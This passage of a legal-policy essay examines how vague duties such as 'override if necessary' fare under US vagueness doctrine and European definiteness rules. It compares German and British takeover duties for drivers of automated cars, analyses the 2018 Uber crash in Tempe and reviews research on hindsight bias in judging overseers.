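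*Johnson* also weakened Regnier's argument. The government pointed out that some crimes were obviously risky, and the Court replied that a vague law is unconstitutional even if it clearly covers some conduct. It had once struck down a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices, even though charging $1,000 for a pound of sugar would surely have violated the ban.

### Civil penalties and laws that require knowledge

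The U.S. Supreme Court has tolerated more vagueness outside the criminal law. *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc.* (1982) concerned an Illinois village ordinance that required a $150 licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs, with fines of $10 to $500 a day for violations. A shop that sold pipes and rolling papers alongside records and jewellery challenged the ordinance before the village had enforced it, and the Court rejected the challenge.

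The Court gave several reasons for leniency. A mistake about the law does less harm when the penalty is civil rather than criminal. Business regulations often cover a narrow subject, and companies can be expected to read them before acting. Companies may also be able to ask the regulator what a rule means, as the shop could have done through a village procedure. A requirement of knowledge or intent, which lawyers call scienter, can also reduce a law's vagueness, particularly in the notice it gives, since a shopkeeper is unlikely to market a pipe for smoking cannabis unintentionally. The Court wanted more clarity where a law might discourage people from exercising free speech or other constitutional rights.

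The village's officials were no clearer about their law than Montana's attorney general had been about his. Their testimony showed confusion about which items needed a licence and heavy reliance on the judgement of police officers. The Court acknowledged the risk of discriminatory enforcement but would not strike down an ordinance that nobody had yet enforced, since the village could still issue clearer regulations. The village admitted that the ordinance, though labelled "civil", was "quasi-criminal", and the Court noted its stigmatising effect. The Court therefore tested it as something close to a criminal law and found that it clearly covered some of the shop's stock.

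### The law is full of standards

Striking down every law that uses a word like "reasonable" would eliminate most of the law of negligence. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), a criminal antitrust case, Justice Holmes observed that the law is full of cases where "a man's fate depends on his estimating rightly" some matter of degree. For example, a jury choosing between murder and manslaughter may have to decide how obvious the danger was. Oklahoma's lawyers made a similar argument in *Connally*, citing many decisions upholding bans on driving faster than was "reasonable or prudent".

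*Stanko* is not typical of American law, and its reasoning is open to doubt even by the Supreme Court's own standards. In *Johnson*, the Court quoted Holmes with approval and said that it did not generally doubt laws that apply a term such as "substantial risk" to real conduct on a particular occasion. Stanko's jury was judging conduct of that kind. The better defence of the ruling is that it was narrow. Nobody had come to harm, Stanko had not lost control, and the police objected only to his speed, which is easy to express as a number. The Montana court expressly left the laws on careless and reckless driving in place.

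Ordinary negligence also has different consequences for the defendant than a speeding offence. A driver who carelessly hits someone usually pays compensation, often through an insurer, and the court has a definite injury to examine. This makes the uncertainty more tolerable, although knowing about the injury also introduces hindsight bias. American courts rarely treat the duty of reasonable care as unconstitutionally vague, and an overseer who faced only a negligence claim would fail with a vagueness challenge based on *Connally*.

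### Foreseeability and definiteness in Europe

European courts reach similar results by asking whether the punishment was foreseeable. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights bans punishing people for an act that was not a crime when they committed it. The European Court of Human Rights reads this to mean that the law must be clear enough for people to foresee the consequences of their acts, if need be with legal advice. In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), it accepted a broadly worded Greek offence of proselytism under Article 7 because settled case law had explained it, though it found that the conviction violated freedom of religion. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager convicted of selling medicines without authority complained that the definition of a medicine was unclear. He lost, partly because the court expects people to take special care to assess the risks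 of their own profession.

A trained overseer would face the same expectation, so Article 7 may protect her less than it would protect a member of the public. But case law could not clarify a new offence of failing to override an AI system until courts had tried the first few defendants.

Article 103(2) of Germany's constitution allows punishment only if a statute defined the offence before the act. German lawyers derive from this a requirement of definiteness, under which the legislature itself must set the main outlines of a crime. It may still use general terms if courts can give them a firm meaning. In 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the broad offence of breach of trust, which covers mismanaging property in one's care, but told the criminal courts to make it more precise through their rulings. It also overturned one conviction because the lower courts had not properly established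 the financial loss. Germany's traffic law also uses a general term, requiring drivers of automated cars to take over in "obvious circumstances".

Calling a penalty administrative makes less difference in Europe than in the United States. Germany's definiteness requirement covers regulatory fines as well as crimes. In *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), the European Court of Human Rights treated a small fine for careless driving as criminal for fair-trial rights, although Germany had reclassified the offence as regulatory. Drafters of European override duties, including those who fill in the EU AI Act's general wording, therefore can't count on the leniency of *Hoffman Estates*.

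### Doubtful cases under precise rules

Numbers and plain nouns do not remove all doubt. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule forbidding vehicles in a public park. The rule clearly covers a car, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. He thought general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases, where a judge must rely on something besides the word itself. Lon Fuller replied that year that even the core depends on purpose. In his example, veterans want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but few people would think the rule was aimed at it.

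The rule "Stop the system when the chlorine alarm sounds" has the same difficulty. It clearly applies when the alarm sounds during normal dosing. If a technician sets off the alarm in a scheduled test, the case resembles Fuller's truck, because the alarm has sounded but nobody wants the operator to stop the plant. If she halts one of three pumps, it is debatable whether she has stopped "the system". These doubts arise in a few unusual cases, and the engineers can deal with most of them by adding a sentence to the rule. Doubts about "if necessary" are more serious because they arise in most of the cases that matter.

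### "The overseer must override if necessary"

Suppose first that a legislature makes it a crime for an overseer to break this duty. As with the Oklahoma wage law, the operator would have to guess what the phrase means. She must guess both what the override has to be necessary for, which might be preventing deaths, preventing illness or keeping the water within legal limits, and how likely the harm has to be. Enforcement would be just as uncertain. Even the perfect operator in the numerical example let some errors through. After any of them, a prosecutor could argue that an override had been necessary, and the wording would give a jury no basis for disagreeing.

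The prosecutor would cite *Nash* and *Johnson*, since the jury would be judging actual conduct on a particular night. This might be enough in many American courts, which presume that a statute is valid and look for a narrower reading before they strike it down. A judge could read "necessary" as "necessary to prevent serious injury". In Montana, a vagueness challenge would probably succeed if no harm had followed. The charge would be most likely to survive against an operator who had watched people being poisoned and done nothing, and least likely against one who had misread an ambiguous display. The operator who misread the display would have a better complaint than Stanko, who could at least check his speed.

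If a regulator enforced the duty against the utility through civil penalties, it would probably survive a vagueness challenge in the United States, because the company has lawyers, works in a narrow field and can ask for guidance. These reasons apply poorly to the operator, who cannot call the regulator for an interpretation in the middle of the night. If she could lose her licence to work, she could also argue that the penalty is civil in name only, as the Court was willing to consider in *Hoffman Estates*.

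An overseer is most likely to encounter the phrase "if necessary" in an employer's manual, where the vagueness doctrine gives her almost no protection. The due process clauses restrain governments, so a private employer can dismiss someone for violating an instruction, however vague, subject to her contract and employment law. Many water utilities are public bodies, but courts give public employers wide latitude too. In *Arnett v. Kennedy* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a law that allowed federal agencies to dismiss staff for "such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service".

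Better drafting would help in all three settings. Adding a purpose, such as "to prevent serious injury to people", would remove the first guess. The operator would know that she didn't have to stop the plant over a billing error, but she still wouldn't know whether a 5% risk of injury was enough to stop it.

Examples can show how much risk is enough if they resemble each other. The Court in *Johnson* objected that burglary, arson, extortion and the use of explosives were too different to show a common level of risk. It compared the list to one of "shades of red" that included navy blue. Dosing without a flow reading and ignoring a stop command would work together as examples, because in both cases the operator has lost control of the chlorine. If the drafter added "producing late reports", the list would be less clear than no list. A list of factors without weights would help little in a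 criminal law, as Montana found.

A knowledge requirement gives the most protection against unfair surprise. A legislature could make it an offence to leave a system running when the overseer knows that it is likely to cause serious injury and that she can safely stop it. Such a law would resemble the reckless-driving law that the Montana court upheld, and it would probably survive in most courts. It would do less to prevent selective enforcement, since prosecutors would still choose which accidents to pursue. It would also excuse an operator who doesn't know of the danger because she never looks at the tank. A drafter could cover her by adding a duty whose performance anyone can check, such as reading and logging the tank level every hour.

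## When a driver must take over from an automated car in Britain and Germany

Some automated cars can drive for long stretches while the person in the driving seat reads e-mails. When such a car reaches the limits of what it can handle, it issues a transition demand, a signal to take over within a set time. Under both German and British law, she is expected to respond. If the car is heading for trouble but has not issued a transition demand, German law still requires her to take over if the problem is obvious. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, however, does not hold her responsible for the driving until she takes control or the time allowed by a transition demand runs out.

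The disagreement arises only because both countries let the driver of an automated car look away from the road. A safety driver in a test car, like the one in the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, has to watch the road throughout.

### Requests and "obvious circumstances" in Germany

Since 2017, section 1b of Germany's Road Traffic Act has let drivers turn away from the traffic and the controls while a "highly or fully automated" system drives. They must remain *wahrnehmungsbereit*, or ready to perceive. They must take over without delay when the system asks them to, or when they realise, or must realise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system as intended no longer hold. Section 1b combines a specific trigger, the system's request, with a more open standard for other cases, though the word "obvious" makes that standard narrower than "if necessary".

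A driver who notices the problem but keeps reading breaches this duty. A driver who doesn't notice it also breaches the duty if a court decides that anyone ready to perceive would have noticed.

In a 2021 report to parliament, *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren*, the German federal government explained that "without delay" means "without culpable hesitation", which depends on the individual case. On that reading, a driver has probably complied if she spends six seconds putting down a laptop and checking her mirrors, but not if she spends them finishing a sentence.

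"Obvious circumstances" is harder to define. *Automated Vehicles* (2022), a joint report by the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, the public bodies that recommend law reforms in England and Wales and in Scotland, gives two examples from the debate in the Bundesrat, Germany's upper house. They are important road signs and bad weather. A driver would notice a snowstorm, which lasts for minutes and darkens the whole windscreen, more easily than a road sign, which is visible for a few seconds to someone who happens to be looking.

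Four days before a parliamentary hearing on the bill, the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) criticised its wording in *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017). It called "without delay", "obvious circumstances" and "intended use" too vague, and complained that the bill's explanatory notes only repeated these terms or substituted other vague ones. It asked how a driver could know whether she was better able than the system to judge the conditions for use. It argued that a driver who kept checking couldn't concentrate on anything else, which defeated the purpose of the technology, but that she risked liability if she stopped. In a survey for the federation, a third of people expected the new law to let drivers do anything except sleep or leave the seat, while 39% expected that they would still have to monitor the system.

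An earlier draft would also have required drivers to notice technical faults and the car's violations of traffic rules, but the government dropped both duties. vzbv welcomed this but wanted manufacturers to build cars that could recognise when they had left their intended conditions, for example when a car using a motorway system left the motorway. The final law partly met this demand, because section 1a requires the car to warn of any use that conflicts with the manufacturer's description. The "obvious circumstances" clause therefore matters most when that warning fails, but a driver who has heard no warning has little reason to look up.

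Four years later, there was still no evidence of how drivers or courts understood the clause. The German federal government conceded that its report required by the Act was not a true evaluation, because no car with such a system had yet received approval. Germany approved the first one in December 2021.

### The remote technical supervisor

Earlier that year, Germany had also passed rules for vehicles that need no driver on board within an approved area. Each vehicle must have a "technical supervisor", a person elsewhere who can switch off the driving system and approve manoeuvres. Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, think the supervisor is probably not meant to drive the vehicle remotely. They compare the role to that of a remote assistant, or a remote user who steps in when the system prompts them.

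Section 1f of the Road Traffic Act sets out the supervisor's duties. When the vehicle proposes an alternative manoeuvre, she must approve it if the data allow her to judge the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. When the vehicle indicates that she should switch off the driving system, she must do so without delay. She must assess signals about the vehicle's technical condition and take any necessary safety measures. If the vehicle brings itself to a safe stop, she must contact the passengers without delay.

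The supervisor has to use judgement in several of these tasks, but in nearly every case a signal from the vehicle prompts her to start. Germany therefore expects less unprompted vigilance from a professional in a control room than from a motorist using a laptop at the wheel. Yet the motorist can see the road through the windscreen, while the supervisor may know only what the vehicle transmits. Bad weather causes difficulty here too. Kleemann and Arzt found it unclear whether an approved operating area is defined only by geography or also excludes conditions such as thick fog.

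### How much warning a driver needs

UN Regulation 157, which took effect in January 2021, was the first international technical standard for cars that let drivers look away from the road. The original version covered speeds of up to 60 km/h on roads with physically separated carriageways and no pedestrians or cyclists. According to the German government's summary, the car must keep driving after it issues a "transition demand", the signal for the driver to take over, and must make the signal more insistent within four seconds. It must also shut off whatever the driver was watching on the built-in screen. If the driver does not respond, the car may begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre" to bring itself to a halt, but it must wait at least ten seconds after the demand began. If there is a severe fault, it may begin the manoeuvre at once.

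The car must wait at least ten seconds for her, but she may not be ready by then. In one simulator study that the government reviewed, drivers with eight seconds' warning performed about as well on average as people who had been driving all along, though some still made mistakes. Another study recommended eight to ten seconds' warning for takeovers that the car can plan. In tests on real roads, drivers did not check their mirrors and blind spots adequately before taking over. Tired drivers given less warning reacted faster but braked too hard.

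vzbv had suggested 40 seconds. Under its proposal, a demand that came at least 40 seconds before the driver was needed would always count as timely, and a shorter warning could be enough in some cases, such as in a car park. Manufacturers would have gained a safe harbour. The difficulty is how far ahead the car would have to foresee a problem. At 60 km/h it covers about 170 metres in ten seconds and 670 metres in 40. It can know about the end of a motorway that far in advance, but often not about a lorry that has just broken down.

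Drivers must also stay awake. In another simulator study in the government's review, nearly half the drivers became tired after about half an hour of monotonous automated driving, and about a quarter showed severe tiredness or briefly fell asleep. Other experiments found that an interesting activity kept people more alert. A driver who watches a film may therefore respond better to a transition demand than one who only watches the road.

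### An experiment with silent alarms

A film is less helpful if the car never issues the demand to take over. The vehicle-inspection company DEKRA and Dresden University of Technology tested such cases on a race circuit. In the experiment, described in DEKRA's *Multitasking Has Its Limits* (2022), 36 people aged 19 to 48 sat in an automated car that drove at up to 50 km/h. They did not know the study's real purpose. A professional safety driver accompanied them and could brake.

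After several uneventful laps, an experimenter in the back pressed a button at set points to create four situations. One was a false alarm, in which the car signalled the driver to take over for no reason. The other three were "silent alarms", in which the driver needed to take over but the car gave no signal. In these, the car drove over the line at a stop sign, drifted slowly into the opposite lane, or swerved to avoid an obstacle that wasn't there. Some participants watched the drive and could intervene if they thought it necessary, while others had a visually demanding task on a tablet. A takeover was successful if the driver made the right manoeuvre before the point of a possible collision.

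Everyone took over after the false alarm. After the silent alarms, 58% to 89% of the people with the tablet failed, depending on the situation, compared with 24% to 61% of those who only had to watch. They did worst at the stop sign, and more than 30% of them failed to correct the drift.

DEKRA presented these results as a reason to doubt that people can do what section 1b requires, but they only partly test this. If the groups were equal in size, each driver accounted for more than five percentage points of their group's result, and having a professional beside them may have made participants slower to act. The situations were also sudden errors by the car, whereas section 1b concerns whether the conditions for using the system have ended. Drivers would have much longer to notice a change such as snow. Still, the people who only watched paid more attention than German law requires, and most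 of them let the car cross the stop line.

### Why the Law Commissions rejected a duty without a demand

The Law Commissions distinguished monitoring from receptivity. A person can respond to a ringing telephone without watching it, and a driver who is reading can likewise respond to a clear signal. But they argued that if the law lets her divert her attention, it cannot hold her accountable for failing to notice a problem.

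The Law Commissions applied this to several events that other rule-makers had left to the driver. SAE International, an engineering body whose levels of automation are widely used, expects the user of a "Level 3" car to feel a tyre blow-out and pull over. The Commissions thought this was too much to ask. Blow-outs killed 612 people in the United States in 2019, and even attentive drivers tend to panic and brake hard. Someone who had just looked up from a screen would probably do worse, and the automated system was better placed to deal with it.

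The Law Commissions had similar doubts about Germany's rule that drivers must take over when obvious circumstances require it. A person who isn't concentrating is unlikely to notice a road sign or that the car has ignored it. French law requires users to take over immediately to let emergency vehicles through, but a user who has a hearing impairment or is playing loud music may not hear the siren. Australia's transport commission proposed a softer duty to respond without "undue" delay. The Law Commissions replied that it may be hard to tell what delay is undue, which is a problem if users can be criminally liable for it.

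They also suspected that these lists reflected the cars' limits rather than what an inattentive person could do. A company whose system did not recognise ambulances could make the user responsible for noticing them and blame her when she missed one. Under the Law Commissions' proposal, a system that can't cope with floods or ambulances must recognise that it has reached its limits and issue a transition demand. If it relies on the user to notice them, the regulator should not authorise it as self-driving. This requirement does not cover exceptionally unlikely events, such as a meteor strike.

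This gives the user a trigger for taking over but moves the open standard to the regulator, who has to decide whether a car is "safe enough" when nobody intervenes. The developer Oxbotica objected that this phrase "leaves room for interpretation and cannot be tested". But a regulator and a manufacturer can argue about its meaning for months with test data in front of them, while a motorist has to decide what is obvious in a few seconds.

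### Objections from the consultation

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3* (2022) analyses the responses to an earlier version of the plan. Of the 84 people and organisations who answered the main question, 50 agreed and six disagreed, while most of the others had reservations. The question combined several proposals, so these figures don't measure support for the rule about silent cars alone. However, the Law Commissions reported that the great majority accepted that rule.

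The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders gave the best counterexample, a small fire inside the car. The driving system may still work perfectly and issue no demand, but anyone can smell smoke, and it's reasonable to expect the user to take control, pull over and deal with the fire. The Law Commissions answered that responding to a fire is not part of the driving task, so their principle was unaffected. This answer is only half convincing, because pulling over is part of driving even if putting out the fire isn't. The example also shows that an inattentive person can recognise some dangers without a signal from the car.

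The Motorcycle Action Group took the position furthest from the Law Commissions', arguing that a driver with any duty to oversee the car remains the responsible operator. That rule would be simple, but it would make the driver liable for things she was free not to watch. By contrast, Mobileye, a developer of automated driving systems, thought that users should not have to respond even to a transition demand, and should take over only once the car had brought itself to a safe state.

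Twenty-eight respondents also raised concerns about the length of the warning. The law firm DAC Beachcroft doubted that drivers could regain awareness of the road within ten seconds unless they had already been paying some attention. If that is right, a short transition period implicitly brings back the duty to monitor. The Law Commissions declined to set a specific length because the evidence was too uncertain. They left it to the regulator to decide whether each manufacturer had shown that its warning was long enough.

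### Sections 46 to 49 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Parliament largely adopted this approach in May 2024, in the part of the Act headed *Criminal liability for vehicle use*. Sections 46 to 49 did not take effect when the Act passed, because ministers must bring them into force by regulations. In 2025 the government said it planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

Section 46 defines the "user-in-charge" as a person who is in an authorised vehicle with an authorised self-driving feature switched on, and who is in a position to control the vehicle but is not controlling it. Under section 47, the user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle is driven, such as speeding or running a red light. This immunity does not cover her own condition or qualifications, so she can still commit an offence by being drunk.

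Under section 48(1), the driver loses her immunity once the transition period after a valid transition demand ends, even if she has not touched the wheel. Section 48(2) makes an exception if the offence results from the vehicle's breach of a particular kind of authorisation requirement. Because this exception matters only after the transition period, it most naturally applies to a car that fails to stop as safely as its authorisation demands when nobody takes over. The driver also loses her immunity if she tampers with the car so that the feature works where it shouldn't.

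Section 49 treats the user-in-charge as the driver for all other purposes, but does not attribute to her what the vehicle did by itself. After she ignores a demand to take over, the law treats her as it would any driver who behaved the same way. A driver who sat reading at the wheel would have little defence to a charge of careless driving.

If the user takes over, she becomes an ordinary driver, perhaps in a situation the car has already made dangerous. The Law Commissions gave the example of a car that turns the wrong way into a one-way street just before its user takes control. They first proposed a defence for a driver who "could not have avoided the offence". The Bar Council thought this too strict, because even competent drivers vary in skill from one moment to the next. Another respondent pointed out that someone who looks up and sees an imminent collision will try to act before fully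 understanding the situation. Section 47(3) therefore protects her from liability for the results of what the car did, unless her conduct after taking over also contributed and fell below the standard reasonably expected of "a careful and competent driver in the circumstances". This open standard applies to how she drove, not to whether she should have intervened.

The rules on proof are less favourable to the defendant. Under section 51 of the Act, a defendant who claims immunity must prove that she was the user-in-charge and that no valid transition demand had expired. If she relies on section 48(2), she only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. She will usually need the car's records in either case.

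### A road closure that the car ignores

Suppose a driver is reading e-mails in slow motorway traffic while using the car's automated driving system as its manufacturer intended. Signs show that the road ahead is closed, but the car does not recognise them and issues no transition demand. It drives through a row of cones at 40 km/h and injures a road worker.

In Germany, a prosecutor would have to rely on obvious circumstances. The court would have to decide whether the closure ended the conditions for using the system, which could depend on the manufacturer's description, and then whether a driver who was entitled to look away must have noticed. The case would be much stronger if the driver had passed a kilometre of flashing lights while every other car changed lanes than if there had been only a single sign. Hindsight bias would work against the driver, since the judge would already know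 the outcome. The car's log could show that the car made no takeover request, but not how conspicuous the signs were to a person reading e-mails. Germany's definiteness rule allows such general terms, but the first defendants would have no earlier rulings to guide them.

In Britain, the driver would be immune, and nobody would need to argue about the signs. The insurer would compensate the worker without proof of fault. The regulator could investigate the company behind the driving system.

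Suppose she looks up, understands the signs and goes back to her e-mails. She has clearly breached the German duty. But section 47 makes no exception for a user who knows of the danger, so on its wording she still commits no driving offence in Britain. The British trigger is too narrow here, and the Law Commissions' main argument doesn't justify that, because it concerned people who could not be expected to notice.

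A legislature could close the gap by requiring the driver to act only on a danger she has actually noticed. This duty would be narrower than Germany's and broader than Britain's. It would excuse a driver who saw nothing, but it would also give drivers a reason not to watch the road, and courts would have to work out what a driver had seen. It might also encourage hasty takeovers. Highways England, which ran England's motorways, warned in the consultation that a disengaged user who intervened unnecessarily could make the outcome worse.

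The two laws also create opposite incentives for a driver who notices the signs but isn't sure what they mean. A German driver who worries about prosecution has a reason to take over defensively. A British driver has a reason to leave the car alone, because she is immune while it drives but a court can judge her driving if she takes over. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers raised this concern when it argued that the law must not discourage users from correcting the car's errors. Section 47(3) reduces the British driver's risk in taking over, but doing nothing remains legally safer for her.

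Finally, suppose the car does recognise the closure and gives her ten seconds to take over. In Britain, she keeps her immunity for the full ten seconds if she leaves the car to drive. If she is still reading when the time runs out, her liability depends partly on how well the car can stop. She commits no offence if it parks safely and legally at the roadside, but she may commit several if it halts in a live motorway lane. German law does not guarantee a driver the full ten seconds. If she spends nine of them finishing an e-mail and then takes the wheel, a court could find that she hesitated culpably, even though the car was still driving itself.

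## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe and judging an overseer after a death

Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez as a safety driver to watch the road while a test car drove itself, so she was not free to read e-mails at the wheel. On the night of 18 March 2018, the car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. This was the first time a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian. Arizona prosecuted Vasquez but not Uber.

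The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB doesn't assign legal fault, and federal law bars anyone from using its accident reports as evidence in a suit for damages.

### Six seconds on Mill Avenue

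The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its sensors first picked up Herzberg, 350 feet ahead. Its software never identified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software changed its label for her, it discarded the record of her movements, so it kept failing to predict that she would walk into the car's lane.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Driver |
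|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects an object and labels it a vehicle, outside the car's path | |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Label alternates between "other" and vehicle | |
| 2.6 | Labels it a bicycle, still outside the car's path | |
| 1.5 | Labels it "other", partly in the lane, and plans to steer around it | |
| 1.2 | Labels it a bicycle, fully in the car's path; one-second pause on braking begins | |
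| 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

Uber deliberately included the pause on braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. In an emergency, the software waited one second while it checked the danger or the driver took over. It gave the driver no signal that the second had begun. After the pause, it braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed down gently, even though harder braking might have made the impact less severe.

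Uber had also arranged for Volvo's collision warning and automatic brakes to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path across the road. Its brakes prevented a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Uber's instructions to drivers combined rules with an open standard. The rules required drivers to hold their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and banned phone use. The duty to take over was much less definite. Drivers had to intervene in emergencies, but the NTSB noted that Uber expected this only when a collision was imminent, not when the software had mislabelled something. Popular Science's *The role of humans in self-driving cars is even more complicated* looked at Uber's materials after the crash and found the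 circumstances for taking over "somewhat unclear". Arizona's 2015 order had required little more than that someone direct the vehicle's movement if necessary.

A driver who waits until a collision is imminent has little time left. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, while Vasquez had about one second. While the car was moving on public roads, she had spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, and she had looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. Streaming service records showed that her personal phone was playing a television programme throughout the trip.

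Uber could have known about such habits. Every car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors seldom looked at the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 drivers who had used phones, and they retrained nine and fired nine. Vasquez's supervisor never reviewed her videos.

About five months before the crash, Uber had also gone from two people in each car to one. Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022) describes how the driver in each pair had called out signs and cyclists while a colleague confirmed on a laptop that the software had detected them. Two drivers whom Uber fired for taking photographs told the magazine that they would never have done so with a colleague beside them. Five days before Herzberg's death, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division emailed executives urging them to put the second person back.

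### The charge and the plea

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county's attorney, Sheila Polk. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) concluded, without giving reasons, that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She also thought the video of the collision was probably misleading, and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen", and when.

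In August 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, which carried four to eight years in prison. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023. Her lawyer asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that Uber had made a crash a matter of time by removing the second employee. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez "had one job and one job only". The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, and the court may reclassify her felony as a misdemeanour if she completes it.

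newmobility.news' *Driver convicted for deadly accident in Uber's self-driving car* (2023) quotes the offence as recklessly exposing someone to "a substantial risk of imminent death or physical injury". In Arizona, a reckless person knows of a risk and disregards it, while a criminally negligent one fails badly to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have seen. Vasquez therefore admitted to the more blameworthy state of mind in return for a lighter sentence. Plea bargains often produce such mismatches. Because she accepted one, no jury decided how much care a safety driver owes to the public.

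### Whether a written trigger would have helped

If Uber had ordered its drivers to take over whenever the car sounded an alert, the car would still have hit Herzberg, because the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. An alert 1.2 seconds before impact, when the software recognised the emergency, would probably have been too late as well. Earlier in the trip, the car had warned Vasquez that it was switching off, and she took control three seconds later. Volvo's own warning, which was disabled, would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact according to the company's simulation, leaving little margin even for a quick driver. With so little time, automatic brakes are a better safeguard than an instruction to a human.

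An earlier trigger is easy to design now that everyone knows which warning sign mattered. An alarm that sounded the third time the software changed its label for an object would have given Vasquez nearly four seconds. In March 2018, an engineer would have needed to know how often the labels also changed for harmless objects, because drivers would have learned to ignore an alarm that sounded every few minutes.

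A trigger tied to the driver's attention looks more useful. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that chimes if the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. A chime set at three seconds would have sounded for seven of Vasquez's glances in the last three minutes, and her supervisor would have had plenty of reports before the car reached Mill Avenue for the second time.

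A rule requiring Vasquez to take over when an alert sounded would have made less difference to the prosecution. She could have argued that she had no duty to take the wheel before then, but the prosecutors blamed her for not watching, and Uber's instructions about that were already precise. Her lawyers said that the television programme was playing on a phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at work messages on another phone on her knee. Even by that account, she was using a phone in a moving car. The rule would have protected her only if it had also allowed her to look away until the alert sounded, as Britain's transition demand does. Uber could not have justified allowing that, because its car relied on her to notice people crossing the road.

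### Experiments on hindsight

Everyone who judged Vasquez knew that somebody had died. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) provides the best-known evidence of how such knowledge affects people's judgement. Students read a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated how likely each of four endings had been. Those who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Fischhoff told other groups that the war had ended differently, and each group gave the ending it had heard a higher probability than the uninformed students did. In a second experiment, he asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but it still affected their answers.

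FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication of this study and two failures. The success, from 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 people. One of the failures, from 2025, concluded that the original study replicates poorly. The evidence for hindsight bias in general is stronger. A meta-analysis of 95 studies by Guilbault and colleagues (2004) found a modest average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. An earlier one, by Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), estimated that the bias would change the decisions of at most 27% of people.

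Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, studied the question in a legal setting. They asked one group to act as officials at a hearing before the winter and decide whether a city should pay staff to tend a drawbridge and guard against floods. The other participants acted as jurors after a flood and decided whether the city had been negligent for not doing so. Some of these jurors heard instructions meant to counteract hindsight bias.

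Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* reports that only 24% of the officials wanted the city to hire the staff, but 56.9% of the jurors said it should have. The instructions made no significant difference. Most of these jurors would therefore have ruled against a city that did what about three quarters of the officials recommended beforehand.

The study had only 76 participants, and its effect is unusually large. If people's estimates of the risk follow a bell curve, the average effect in the 2004 meta-analysis would raise 24% to only about 38%. That increase is still serious for a defendant, because a verdict is yes or no, and a small change in a juror's estimate can turn an acquittal into a finding of fault.

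Some of the change may also be reasonable, since a flood is evidence that floods were more likely than the city's experts believed. But legal negligence depends on what the city should have known before the winter. Similarly, the Tempe crash revealed that Uber's software could not cope with a pedestrian in the middle of a road, but it is little evidence of what Vasquez knew that evening.

Uber's disciplinary record gives a rough idea of how people judged the same conduct when nobody died. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, Vasquez looked down for 26.5 seconds, and nobody was hurt. If a supervisor had seen the footage, she would probably have faced retraining or dismissal, like the 18 drivers whom Uber caught. The difference between that and a possible eight years in prison is partly due to the law, because homicide requires a death and the law openly punishes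 harm more than near misses. But bias can also make the five-second glance before the crash seem more reckless than the earlier one, which left the car unwatched for five times as long.

### Rules and customs fixed beforehand

Jeffrey Rachlinski, one of the two researchers in the flood study, proposed a remedy in *A Positive Psychological Theory of Judging in Hindsight* (1998). He argued that courts cannot remove hindsight bias, because warnings don't work and no judge can forget how a case ended. But he said they can often ask whether the defendant complied with a regulation or industry custom that predated the accident, instead of asking how foreseeable the accident was.

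American courts already do something similar when they decline to second-guess most honest decisions by company directors, and when they generally don't let juries treat repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence. Rachlinski thought that without a reliable benchmark, a negligence standard comes close to making people liable for every accident they cause.

A later study of about 900 judges gives this some support. Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich (2011) asked them whether the police had sufficient grounds for a search. Judges who knew that the search had uncovered evidence ruled much like those who did not know the result. The researchers suggested that the detailed case law on searches may keep judges from relying on intuition. This is a conjecture, since they didn't compare searches with a field that lacked such law, but it fits the claim that established rules protect defendants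 from hindsight.

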